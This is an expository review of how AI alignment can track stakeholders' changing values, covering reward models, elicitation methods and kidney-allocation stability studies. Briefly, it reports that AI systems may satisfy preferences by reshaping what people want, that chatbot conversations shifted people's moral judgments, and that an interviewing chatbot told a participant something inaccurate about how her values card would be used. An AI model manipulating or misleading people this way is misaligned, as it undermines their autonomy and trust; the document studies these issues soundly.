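# Tracking stakeholders' values as situations change, for AI alignment

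## What does it mean to track people's values?

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in ways that fit the values of the people they affect. Developers usually ask people to make some choices, train a model to predict those choices, and then train the AI system to do what the model predicts people would prefer. The choices all date from one period, but circumstances, opinions and populations keep changing, so a system that fits people's values well at first may fit them badly a few years later. Tracking people's values means noticing such changes, working out what kind they are, and adjusting the system when they warrant it.

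A system has snapshot alignment with a population when it agrees with the population's values at one date. Change alignment is a harder standard, which good snapshot alignment does not guarantee. It requires the system to shift in the same direction as the population's values, by about the same amount and at about the same time.

### Stakeholders, values and preferences

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two suitable patients, A and B. Researchers often study this decision, partly because it is morally hard and partly because software already helps make similar ones. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. Algorithms work out these swaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

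A stakeholder is a person or group that an AI system's actions affect, whether or not they use it. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) lists patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff as stakeholders in kidney exchanges. A patient's children are stakeholders too, although they never use the software. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 articles, found that most research attention went to developers and users.

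A value is something a person considers important and uses to judge options across many situations. Most of the articles in that review use the account of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as a system in which some support each other and others conflict. Power and achievement, for instance, can conflict with benevolence. Values in this sense are very abstract. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a polluting factory that one person defends out of concern for the community, because it brings jobs, and another opposes out of the same concern.

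A preference is a person's ranking of particular options in a particular situation, such as giving a kidney to A rather than B. It can follow from a value, such as saving as many years of life as possible. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers often use the two words interchangeably, which hides the fact that a preference can change while the value behind it stays the same. For example, if new tests show that B would live longer with the kidney than A would, a person who cares about years of life will switch from A to B. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a record of preferences alone omits information that would help predict the next choice.

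Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to reveal their values or preferences, such as choices, surveys, interviews or deliberation. Research on kidney allocation usually uses a series of paired comparisons, in which participants see two patients and choose which one should get the kidney.

### The one-time procedure

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral Change or Noise?* that the standard way to build AI for moral decisions is to elicit people's preferences once. A project on kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues is an example. Between fall 2016 and summer 2017 they asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient ought to count. They kept the three most popular kinds (age, health-related behavior and general health) and gave each two levels, for example 30 or 70 years old, which makes eight possible patients. Another 289 people each chose between the patients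 in all 28 possible pairs. From the 8,092 answers the researchers computed a score for each kind of patient, then used the scores in a matching algorithm to break ties between solutions that gave equally many transplants. In simulations, the highest-scoring patients still found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones.

The researchers offered this as a proof of concept and did not recommend the scores for real use. A hospital that adopted them would allocate kidneys by judgments from 2017 until somebody collected new ones. It would also rely on what *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes as "a single static utility function", meaning one fixed scoring rule for all of society.

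Chatbot developers follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use the record to train a reward model, which scores how much people would prefer a given output. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People's preferences enter only at the second step, and after that the reward model stands in for the people. This procedure is now one of several stages in preparing a language model for use. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but still learn from a record of past choices.

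### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, researchers in both fields commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between pairs. Every option has a score, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, which approaches 100 percent as A's lead grows. Keswani and colleagues model each patient's score as a weighted sum of the patient's features. Their eight features include the years of life a transplant would add and the number of dependent children. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that the public counted dependents as relevant in earlier surveys, though they are not a medical factor. In an invented example, the weights are 0.10 per year and 0.30 per child.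 Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two.

Score of A = (0.10 × 20) + (0.30 × 0) = 2.0

Score of B = (0.10 × 10) + (0.30 × 2) = 1.6

A leads by 0.4, so the model predicts that a respondent chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60 percent.

Training reverses this calculation. The choices are known, and the computer searches for the weights that make them as probable as possible. When a respondent chose A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to A, which is about 0.51 for a probability of 60 percent and about 0.92 for 40 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in score. A chatbot's reward model uses the same penalty, but a neural network computes the score from the text of an answer instead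 of adding up a handful of features.

Only the differences between scores affect the model's predictions, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. A large difference doesn't show that one option matters much more than another. Freedman and colleagues used an equivalent form of the model, with ratios instead of differences. Their top patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. These scores meant that people would choose the first patient over the second about 81 percent of the time. Freedman and colleagues warned against concluding that saving the first patient was more than four times as important. If pooled answers show A chosen 60 percent of the time, that could describe people who each waver between A and B, or a group in which six in ten firmly choose A and the rest firmly choose B.

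### Four reasons why old data go wrong

Suppose the hospital fitted those weights some years ago and now wants to reuse them. At least four things could have made the old data wrong, and each needs a different response.

The situation may have changed while values stayed the same. Suppose a new drug protects transplants like B's, so that B would now gain 16 years instead of 10. B's score rises to 2.2, which puts B ahead by 0.2, and the probability of choosing A falls to 45 percent. The old weights still apply, and the hospital only has to enter the new facts. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, planned for this kind of change, because the results an allocation policy can achieve depend on the patient population, donor supply and clinical practice, all of which shift. They asked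 people to compare hypothetical results for the whole system, and learned weights that can be applied to whatever results become achievable later.

This repair is limited because a weight reflects a value under the circumstances of the survey. A respondent may favor parents because their children would otherwise go without care. If the state starts to guarantee that care, the respondent will probably give less weight to whether someone has children, even though their concern for children's welfare hasn't changed. For a similar reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that reward models will be reliable outside the context in which people gave their judgments.

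Value change here means a lasting change in what a person or population holds important. If the two patients are the same as they were at first, but respondents now give each child a weight of 0.70, B's score becomes 2.4 and the probability of choosing A drops to 40 percent. Updating the medical facts won't fix the error, which is in the weights, so the hospital has to ask people again.

The set of stakeholders may have changed even though no individual's values have. Suppose the hospital begins to share kidneys with a neighboring region of equal size, whose residents have always given a child a weight of 0.70. Half of the stakeholders now choose A with 60 percent probability and the other half with 40 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Asking the original respondents again would not reveal this change, so the hospital has to ask the neighboring region's residents.

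Another possibility is that the answers were noisy to begin with. The Bradley-Terry model treats every choice as partly random. If the 60 percent describes one person's own wavering, that person has a 48 percent chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of giving two different answers when asked twice, even if their values haven't changed. For an easier pair, with a lead of 3 instead of 0.4, the figure is about 9 percent. How often a person answers the same question differently when asked again is called response instability. Keswani and colleagues measured it at 6 to 20 percent on average in repeated kidney comparisons. A system that adjusted itself after every such reversal would be following noise, and would do better to collect more answers before changing anything.

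These causes can look alike in the hospital's records. If 60 percent of respondents chose A in the old survey and 45 percent chose it in the new one, the hospital can't tell from the totals alone whether the medicine changed, people changed their minds, the group's membership changed, or the difference came from a small sample.

How quickly something changes is a partial clue to what is changing. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that the context can change between one decision and the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient's room and meets a doctor in the corridor. They suggest that stakeholders and their values change more slowly, and that the values of a whole society change over years, decades or even centuries. Their example is the duel, once an accepted answer to an insult and now a crime in many countries. They based this account on what researchers have written, and nobody measured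 the rates. They also put people who change their minds in the same category as people who join or leave the group, though detecting these two kinds of change takes different surveys.

### When preferences misstate what matters

Recent, carefully collected data from a population that hasn't changed can still mislead, because people's preferences do not always reflect what matters to them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gathers several reasons for this from philosophy and economics, one of which is that people may be misinformed. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues, patients with skin cancer in remission ranked below otherwise identical patients. The researchers said that anyone making such judgments for a real exchange should be able to get expert advice on the prognosis. Some respondents might well choose differently with that advice.

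People also adapt their wants to hardship, a point that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A patient who has spent years on dialysis may give up hoping for a transplant and report being content to wait. An allocation system that relied on this report would move the patient down the waiting list, and the patients with the worst prospects would suffer most from the mistake. Observing behavior instead of asking questions has the same problem, because what people do depends on what their circumstances allow.

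*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A system could therefore score well on satisfying preferences by changing what people want.

### Evidence from people and from simulations

Evidence about changing values comes from real people and from simulations. To study real people, researchers ask the same participants the same questions more than once. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants rate 52 fixed items in seven surveys, forecast their own later ratings, and answer questions about preferences related to events they have planned. These data are the standard for judging all other evidence, but they are slow to collect and participants drop out. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Researchers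 also cannot observe how people respond to a situation that has not yet arisen.

Papers in this literature use the word "simulation" for very different things. Freedman and colleagues simulated the kidney exchange itself, with patients and donors arriving and leaving each day, and took the scores from real respondents. Such a simulation shows the consequences of people's judgments, but not how those judgments might change.

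Other researchers simulate people with a mathematical model. *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalized summaries of reviews, gives an artificial user starting and final weights and moves the weights from one set to the other in a straight line. In the kidney example, the weight on a child would rise steadily from 0.30 to 0.70, and A and B would tie halfway, at 0.50. In *PEARL* (2026), 75 percent of the artificial users change quickly over three rounds of training and then stop changing, on the reasoning that real preferences settle after a transition. Because the researchers specify the change, they know the user's true preferences at every moment and can measure how well a learning method tracks them. In *PREFER*, the methods lagged behind the changes because feedback arrived only after each interaction. These tests cannot show whether real people change in a straight line, settle down,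 or change at all.

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a given person or kind of person would. One built from detailed data about a single real person is called a digital twin. If researchers ask a simulated respondent about A and B, then describe the new drug and ask again, the second answer may differ even though nobody wrote a rule for the change. Because the answer comes from patterns the model learned from text, it might reflect how people would react, but only a comparison with real people can show whether it does. Zilberstein and colleagues made a related comparison. They gave language models their participants' own explanations and earlier answers, and had the models predict choices. None of the models was more accurate than a simple weighted sum.

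## How can values be elicited for a particular situation?

A hospital that suspects its old weights are out of date has to elicit people's values again. It could show people new pairs of patients, give them a general questionnaire about values, interview them, or look for values in what they have already written or said. An AI system can act on some of the resulting records more directly than on others.

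| Procedure | What people do | What researchers record | How an AI system can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choices | Pick one of two options | The option each person picked | Weights fitted to the choices predict new ones | Many answers per person |
| Value questionnaire | Rate general statements | A score for each value | Only with a rule that links values to options | The work of finding that rule |
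| Open interview | Explain what matters in one situation | A written description of a value | As an instruction, or a standard for rating answers | Participants' time and computation |
| Analysis of writing or speech | Discuss an issue in their own words | Labels for the values in each passage | Only with a rule that links values to options | People to label examples, and labeling errors |

### Paired choices and questionnaires

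Paired choices need the least conversion, because people are making the same kind of decision that the system will face. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the answers gives weights that also apply to new patients. However, the number of questions grows quickly. Freedman and colleagues needed 28 pairs to cover three facts about each patient, and a fourth fact with two levels would have raised that to 120. Researchers can ask about only a sample of the pairs, but they still learn only about the facts they chose to show. A respondent who cares how long each patient has waited can't express this if the descriptions leave out waiting time.

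Value questionnaires are about life in general. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important each value on a list is as a guiding principle in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, also by Schwartz, they read short descriptions of different people and rate how much they resemble each one. Some respondents rate nearly everything as important, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each score to show that person's relative priorities.

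The same scores can inform many decisions without settling any of them. Two respondents who both score high on benevolence may favor different patients. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) note in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that critics have called such questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. A system that starts from general scores also needs a rule for which options serve which values, and a poor rule can lead to bad decisions even when the scores are accurate.

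### Finding values in what people write and say

Liscio and colleagues faced this problem when they analyzed a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In 2020, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. The researchers wanted to rank five values for each person, including cost-effectiveness, cooperation and self-determination. They linked a value to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option, across all participants, mentioned the value. A person's score for a value was the total number of points they gave to the options linked to it. For example, cooperation was linked to the first, second, third and sixth options, so someone who gave these options 10, 20, 30 and 20 points scored 80 for cooperation.

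Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so it scored 100 for everybody and came first or tied for first whatever they chose. The written explanations helped correct this. If a person justified an option by citing cooperation but not cost, the researchers deleted the link between that option and cost-effectiveness for that person. With two further corrections, the rankings matched human judgments 2.64 times as often as rankings from choices alone. Rankings from the explanations alone did almost as well.

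The human judgments were themselves unreliable. Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged (45 percent), and the figure of 2.64 is based on those 122. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

Large surveys and online discussions contain too much text for people to label by hand, so researchers train programs on labeled examples. A language model trained on four people's labels for the 3,229 explanations in the energy survey reached an F1 score of 0.64 out of 1. This score combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the true labels it found. *Less Is Moral* (2026) tested a program that detects moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in posts about COVID-19. Three people labeled 100 posts without seeing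 the program's output. Given one post that expressed a concern and one that did not, the program scored the first higher about 84 percent of the time. Its average precision, which drops when many of the flagged posts are false alarms, was 0.56. Programs like this can show that a concern is becoming more common in a large group, but they are too unreliable to establish what one patient or donor values.

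*Uncovering Value Dynamics in Conversations Using Computational Methods* (Chopra, 2025), a master's thesis, applies the same approach to speech. Chopra built a tool that compares each spoken sentence with example sentences for different values and assigns it the value that matches best. At a leadership conference, the tool's results differed from the priorities that participants had reported beforehand, a mismatch Chopra calls the "Value Expression Gap". The gap may mean that people talk about different values from those they profess, but it may also mean that the tool mislabeled sentences or that the topic of the conversation brought up some values more than others.

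### Moral Graph Elicitation

An interviewer can ask what a person meant. Interviews used to be too expensive for large samples, but a language model can now conduct hundreds at once. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents the best-developed procedure of this kind, Moral Graph Elicitation, which was designed to guide chatbots.

One approach describes a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, provided that the person cares about it for its own sake. Its proponents argue that words such as "honesty" or "freedom" are too vague to judge a chatbot's answer by. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Checking for quiet reflects a value because it concerns the friendship, while being open is only a practical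 condition.

The procedure starts with a concrete question to a chatbot. In the trial, participants chose one of three divisive questions: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters carried. The participant writes what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and GPT-4 then interviews them. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects. GPT-4 may also ask about a time when the participant lived by the value, or about someone they admire who does.

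GPT-4 uses the interview to write a "values card", with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things for the chatbot to attend to. Under one card, "Igniting Curiosity", the chatbot should look for signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide users toward their passions. The participant can ask for changes. If an earlier participant's card appears to express the same value, the system shows that card instead and asks whether it fits.

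Next, participants compare values. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a person moves from one value to another in a particular context. In one story, a person who wanted to instill discipline realizes that the aim was always a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can lead there more effectively. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. Here, becoming wiser means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.

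When a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with the context. Together, the arrows form the moral graph. The researchers find the leading values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose some participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and others judge a third value wiser than curiosity. The third value then gains from the support for curiosity, even if nobody compared it with discipline. A chatbot could look up the leading card for a conversation's context and follow its list.

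The trial's 500 participants resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and each used about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. About 97 percent arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. Afterward, 89.1 percent of participants said they felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value's place in the graph was fair, even when others had judged a different value wiser.

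These percentages are weak evidence that the graph captures what people value. Participants rated their experience right after a chatbot spent several minutes asking about their lives and restating their answers with approval. They could have enjoyed this even if the card was inaccurate. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison groups on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short statements, and Moral Graph Elicitation got higher ratings. But the groups differed in how much personal attention they received as well as in how well the method recorded their values.

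In one published transcript, a participant approved a card without agreeing to how it would be used. She began by saying that abortion is murder, and the interview produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her faith. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only its conversations with her, although the study was meant to build one graph for everyone. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting it but did not add that limit.

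The judgments of wisdom have a similar weakness. The researchers told GPT-4 to write each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving other participants a story in which the change runs in the opposite direction. If majorities approved both, the arrows would reflect the storytelling. Each arrow also received few votes, at most 15 on average, since 500 people judged three stories each, for a total of 1,500 votes. In a comment on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post that announced the method, one reader asked how the results would change if details of the process were varied in sensible ways. The trial did not test this.

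Participants also saw a mix of cards from their own question and the other two questions, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 percent of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were so general that they applied equally to advice on abortion and a factual question about weapons.

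An interviewer can also change the values it is supposed to record. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. They talked with a chatbot during a session of about an hour, and judged the same acts again two weeks later. If the effects of short conversations last two weeks, a hospital that used a chatbot to interview its stakeholders would need a comparison group that wasn't interviewed.

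Predicting people's later choices is a better test of the record than satisfaction. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) includes this test. People play a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model infers their values from it. A few days later they answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get half off at a café, and the researchers compare the answers with the model's predictions. Moral Graph Elicitation has not been tested this way, and the 2024 trial did not train a chatbot on the graph. The three researchers who developed it later joined a larger group to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which covers the wider family of methods that represent values together with their reasons. The paper describes this family as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

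### Steering a model with named attributes

A medic deciding which casualty to treat first has no time for an interview or 28 comparisons, and the next decision may involve different injuries. Attribute-based alignment is meant to separate the person's values from the details of each case. Developers name a few attributes, such as fairness or care, and the decision-maker states in advance how options should rate on each. When a case arrives, a model estimates how well each option fits this profile.

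Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, developed a version called few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute, a language model receives a definition, five similar cases with their correct scores, and all the options in the new case. It writes a reason and then a score for every option. The profile lists a target level between 0 and 1 for each attribute, and a formula selects the option whose scores are closest to those targets. Because the formula makes the choice, the language model's own leanings have less influence on it.

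Suppose a medic's target is 1.0 for fairness and 0.5 for loyalty. Treating a stranger first scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.2 for loyalty, while treating a colleague first scores 0.4 and 0.6.

Distance for the stranger = √((1.0 − 0.9)² + (0.5 − 0.2)²) = 0.32

Distance for the colleague = √((1.0 − 0.4)² + (0.5 − 0.6)²) = 0.61

The formula selects the stranger. A target level specifies how much loyalty an option should show, but not how much it matters if the option misses that level. Specifying that would take a separate weight. If a miss on loyalty counted five times as much as a miss on fairness, the formula would select the colleague. Adams and colleagues leave such weights to future work.

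Earlier researchers had tried attribute-based alignment on medical triage by describing the desired attributes in a prompt. Adams and colleagues compared their method with this approach in two tests on other material. One used 336 moral questions from an online forum, with chatbot answers that crowdworkers had labeled for six moral concerns. The other used 500 requests from HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The correct answer was the one whose human labels were closest to the target. Random choice would be right about half the time. The percentages below are averages over 60 targets for the moral questions and 50 for HelpSteer2.

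| Test | Size of language model | Target described in prompt | Few-shot comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The new method did better in every comparison, but on moral questions it was right less than 60 percent of the time, which is far too low for triage. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters scored less than one point higher on the moral questions. The labels may be part of the problem, since only three crowdworkers labeled each answer, and they often disagreed about which concerns applied.

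When values change, the researchers can apply a new target to the model's saved scores for the options without running the model again. A change in the situation takes more computation because the model has to score the new options on every attribute, and the method was slower than the alternatives. The study took its targets from a grid of possible values and involved no actual decision-makers. It remains untested whether a medic can express what matters as a few numbers and would agree with the resulting decisions.

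### Choosing the next question

People tire or leave after a limited number of questions, so researchers want to learn as much as possible from each answer. Suppose the hospital knows that a respondent gives each added year of life a weight of 0.10, and believes the weight for each dependent child is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.70. The table shows what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for four possible questions.

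| Patient A | Patient B | Chance of choosing A if a child's weight is 0.30 | Chance if it is 0.70 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, no children | 10 years, two children | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 30 years, no children | 10 years, four children | 69% | 31% | 0.11 bits |
| 20 years, no children | 10 years, no children | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 10 years, no children | 10 years, no children | 50% | 50% | 0 |

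If the respondent chooses A in the first question, the hospital's confidence in the lower weight rises from 50 to 60 percent. The same choice in the second question raises it to 69 percent. The last two questions don't change the hospital's confidence, because the expected answers are the same under both weights.

The last column shows how much an answer reduces the hospital's uncertainty on average. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, and also the hospital's uncertainty about the weight before it asks anything. The second question gives almost four times as much information as the first. After each answer, the hospital can update its confidence in the two weights and calculate which question to ask next. Choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict isn't enough, because the answer about the two identical patients is a toss-up but doesn't depend on the weight given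 to a child.

This calculation is only as good as its list of possible explanations. If the respondent mostly cares about waiting time but the list omits it, the hospital will ask efficient questions about children without learning this. Edelman and colleagues argue that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so nobody can choose among them without some theory of what people value. To learn whether someone values integrity, for instance, a researcher must already know that it shows up in conflicts between telling the truth and being kind. An open interview before the paired choices can help draw up the list.

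Active selection doesn't always help. Liscio and colleagues used it on the energy survey to decide which participants to consult rather than which questions to ask. They selected the people whose choices suggested values most different from those in their written explanations, then retrained the language model on the correct labels for those explanations. Selecting people at random worked about as well. The method tended to pick people who had written very little, so the apparent conflict often came from missing text.

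### Do general values predict concrete choices?

Questionnaires and attribute profiles would save a lot of effort if people's general priorities predicted what they choose in a particular case. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report the most detailed test of this for AI in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using data on 1,396 people from many countries. Participants first rated how important it was that a chatbot's answers were, for example, factual, safe or creative. They then held about six conversations each. In each one, up to four language models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

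The researchers checked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. They found almost no relationship when they measured attributes with simple features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. A relationship appeared when they instead used other participants' judgments of how strong each model was on the attribute. For example, people who gave creativity higher priority tended to favor models that others found creative. The effect was small, at about 0.9 rating points for a typical difference in priority and a typical difference between models. So part of the apparent gap between stated priorities and ratings comes from poor measures of what people mean by words such as "safe".

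Length had the strongest influence of the text features, though the survey had not mentioned it. A typical increase in length went with 5.6 more rating points. The relative importance participants gave to their general priorities did not show who cared about length, but their specific comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

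People's stated priorities and comments did little to help predict their individual choices. A model of the average participant put two answers in the right order 65.8 percent of the time. Four ways of adding a person's stated priorities changed this by −0.23 to +0.02 percentage points. Adding their specific comments gained 0.13 points, while a better model of the average participant gained 1.11. Weights learned from a person's own earlier ratings didn't improve the ordering either. Six conversations are probably too few to learn what is distinctive about someone, so the result doesn't show that stated priorities are worse than observed behavior.

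*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of parents choosing schools, found a moderate gap between the weights that best explained parents' choices and the weights parents believed they had used. Replacing one set with the other would have changed 16 percent of 2,828 choices. The choice-based weights also had an average correlation of only 0.39 with a separate measure of each attribute's importance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fairly inaccurate weights can still predict most choices, because one option is often clearly better under either set. The errors matter in close cases, which are also where a hospital would most want guidance.

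People do much better when they describe choices they have just made. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then report how much each attribute counted. On average, the reports correlated with the weights fitted to the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. Many participants relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't merely inferring the weights from their own behavior.

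These participants had a list of the attributes in front of them and were reporting on one specific kind of decision, whereas a value questionnaire covers a whole life. People may be less candid, or less sure, about their reasons in a moral dilemma, such as favoring one patient over another, than about their reasons for choosing a home or a film. A hospital could easily check this by asking respondents, after a series of kidney choices, how much each fact had counted. It could then use its remaining questions to examine the facts whose reported and fitted weights disagree.

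## When people's answers change, is it a change of values or noise?

Suppose the hospital shows someone the same two patients on Monday and Thursday, and the person picks A on Monday and B on Thursday. They may have changed their mind about what matters, or they may have been tired, or found the patients so evenly matched that either choice would do.

### Repeating the same choices

Keswani and colleagues designed their kidney study around this problem. They invited people to five online sessions of about 22 minutes each, on average 45 hours apart. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of patients. Most pairs had randomly chosen features, but the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features each time to make the repeats harder to recognize. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least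 three sessions, and so saw each repeated pair about six to ten times.

In two of the repeated pairs, seven of the eight features favored the same patient. In two others, each patient had the advantage on two features and the rest were equal. In the two hardest pairs, each patient had the advantage on four.

The study's measure of response stability compares a person's answers to a repeated pair with the answer they gave most often:

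Response stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times they saw the pair

Someone who chose A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 percent and an instability of 20 percent, but the chance that two of their answers differ is about 32 percent (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The measure also slightly overstates stability when there are few repetitions, because the researchers identify the "usual" patient only after seeing the answers. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would score about 66 percent on average.

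Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 percent and was lowest for pairs in which nearly all the features favored one patient. People's answers were less stable when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, when they considered more features, and when they spent longer on the decision.

Model stability uses all 60 choices in a session. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the person's choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and measured how far the models agreed beyond what chance would produce:

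Model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85 percent of the pairs and chance would give 50 percent, model stability is 0.70. If their predictions are identical, it is 1. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the relationship was weak (correlation −0.12).

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

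| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What the fitted models showed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at the start, then growing reliance on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at the start, then a similar narrowing |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout, with little change in their importance |
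| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with large changes in their importance |

The researchers propose a different mechanism for each pattern. People in the first two groups seem to have simplified their decisions as they went along. Those with unstable answers but stable models may have had a steady but complicated way of deciding, which left them with many close calls. Those whose answers and models were both unstable may have treated every case separately or answered partly at random. They also decided faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models.

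The evidence for large changes in the last group is weaker than it looks. The researchers added up the squared changes in each feature's importance from session to session and found that this total rose over time, with a correlation of 0.74. But adding squared changes can never lower the total, so it would rise even for someone whose feature importances only fluctuated around the same values.

Neural networks trained separately for each person with the Bradley-Terry method had a prediction error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on everyone's pooled answers, but it predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

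The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. If people's answers just varied around fixed weights, the models' error would be high but wouldn't grow over time. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the error did grow. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant for those trained on the second. It was a few percentage points in the study's regressions.

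This suggests that constant noise wasn't the only cause, but the other cause need not have been a change in values. People may have answered more carelessly as the sessions went on, which would make later answers harder to predict even if their weights stayed fixed. Running the test in reverse would help distinguish these explanations. A model trained on the last session should do worse on the first session than on the fourth if weights drift, but better on the first if people only became more careless.

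All of this happened within about two weeks. The participants were laypeople judging invented patients. Surgeons or people waiting for a kidney might be more consistent or less consistent than they were.

### Noise in the models

A model fitted to 60 answers is uncertain, so two sessions can produce different models even when the person hasn't changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how large this effect is. The researchers asked people which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed 19 people who saw four features per patient and 52 who saw five. For comparison, they simulated a person who always follows the same strict rule, such as favoring the patient who has waited longer and using other features only to break ties.

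| Whose models the researchers compared | Average agreement, four features | Average agreement, five features |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75% | 73% |
| The same person in two sessions | 81% | 80% |
| A simulated person who never wavers | 88% | 89% |

Models of the perfectly consistent simulated person still differed on 11 or 12 percent of pairs. Real people's models differed on 19 or 20 percent, so fitting error could account for more than half of the apparent change. Boerstler and colleagues took the rest as evidence that people changed how they decided. But their simulated person never made a random choice, and a real person with fixed weights who sometimes chose randomly when the options were close would also produce less consistent models. A better comparison would be a simulated person with fixed weights who reverses as many answers as real people do.

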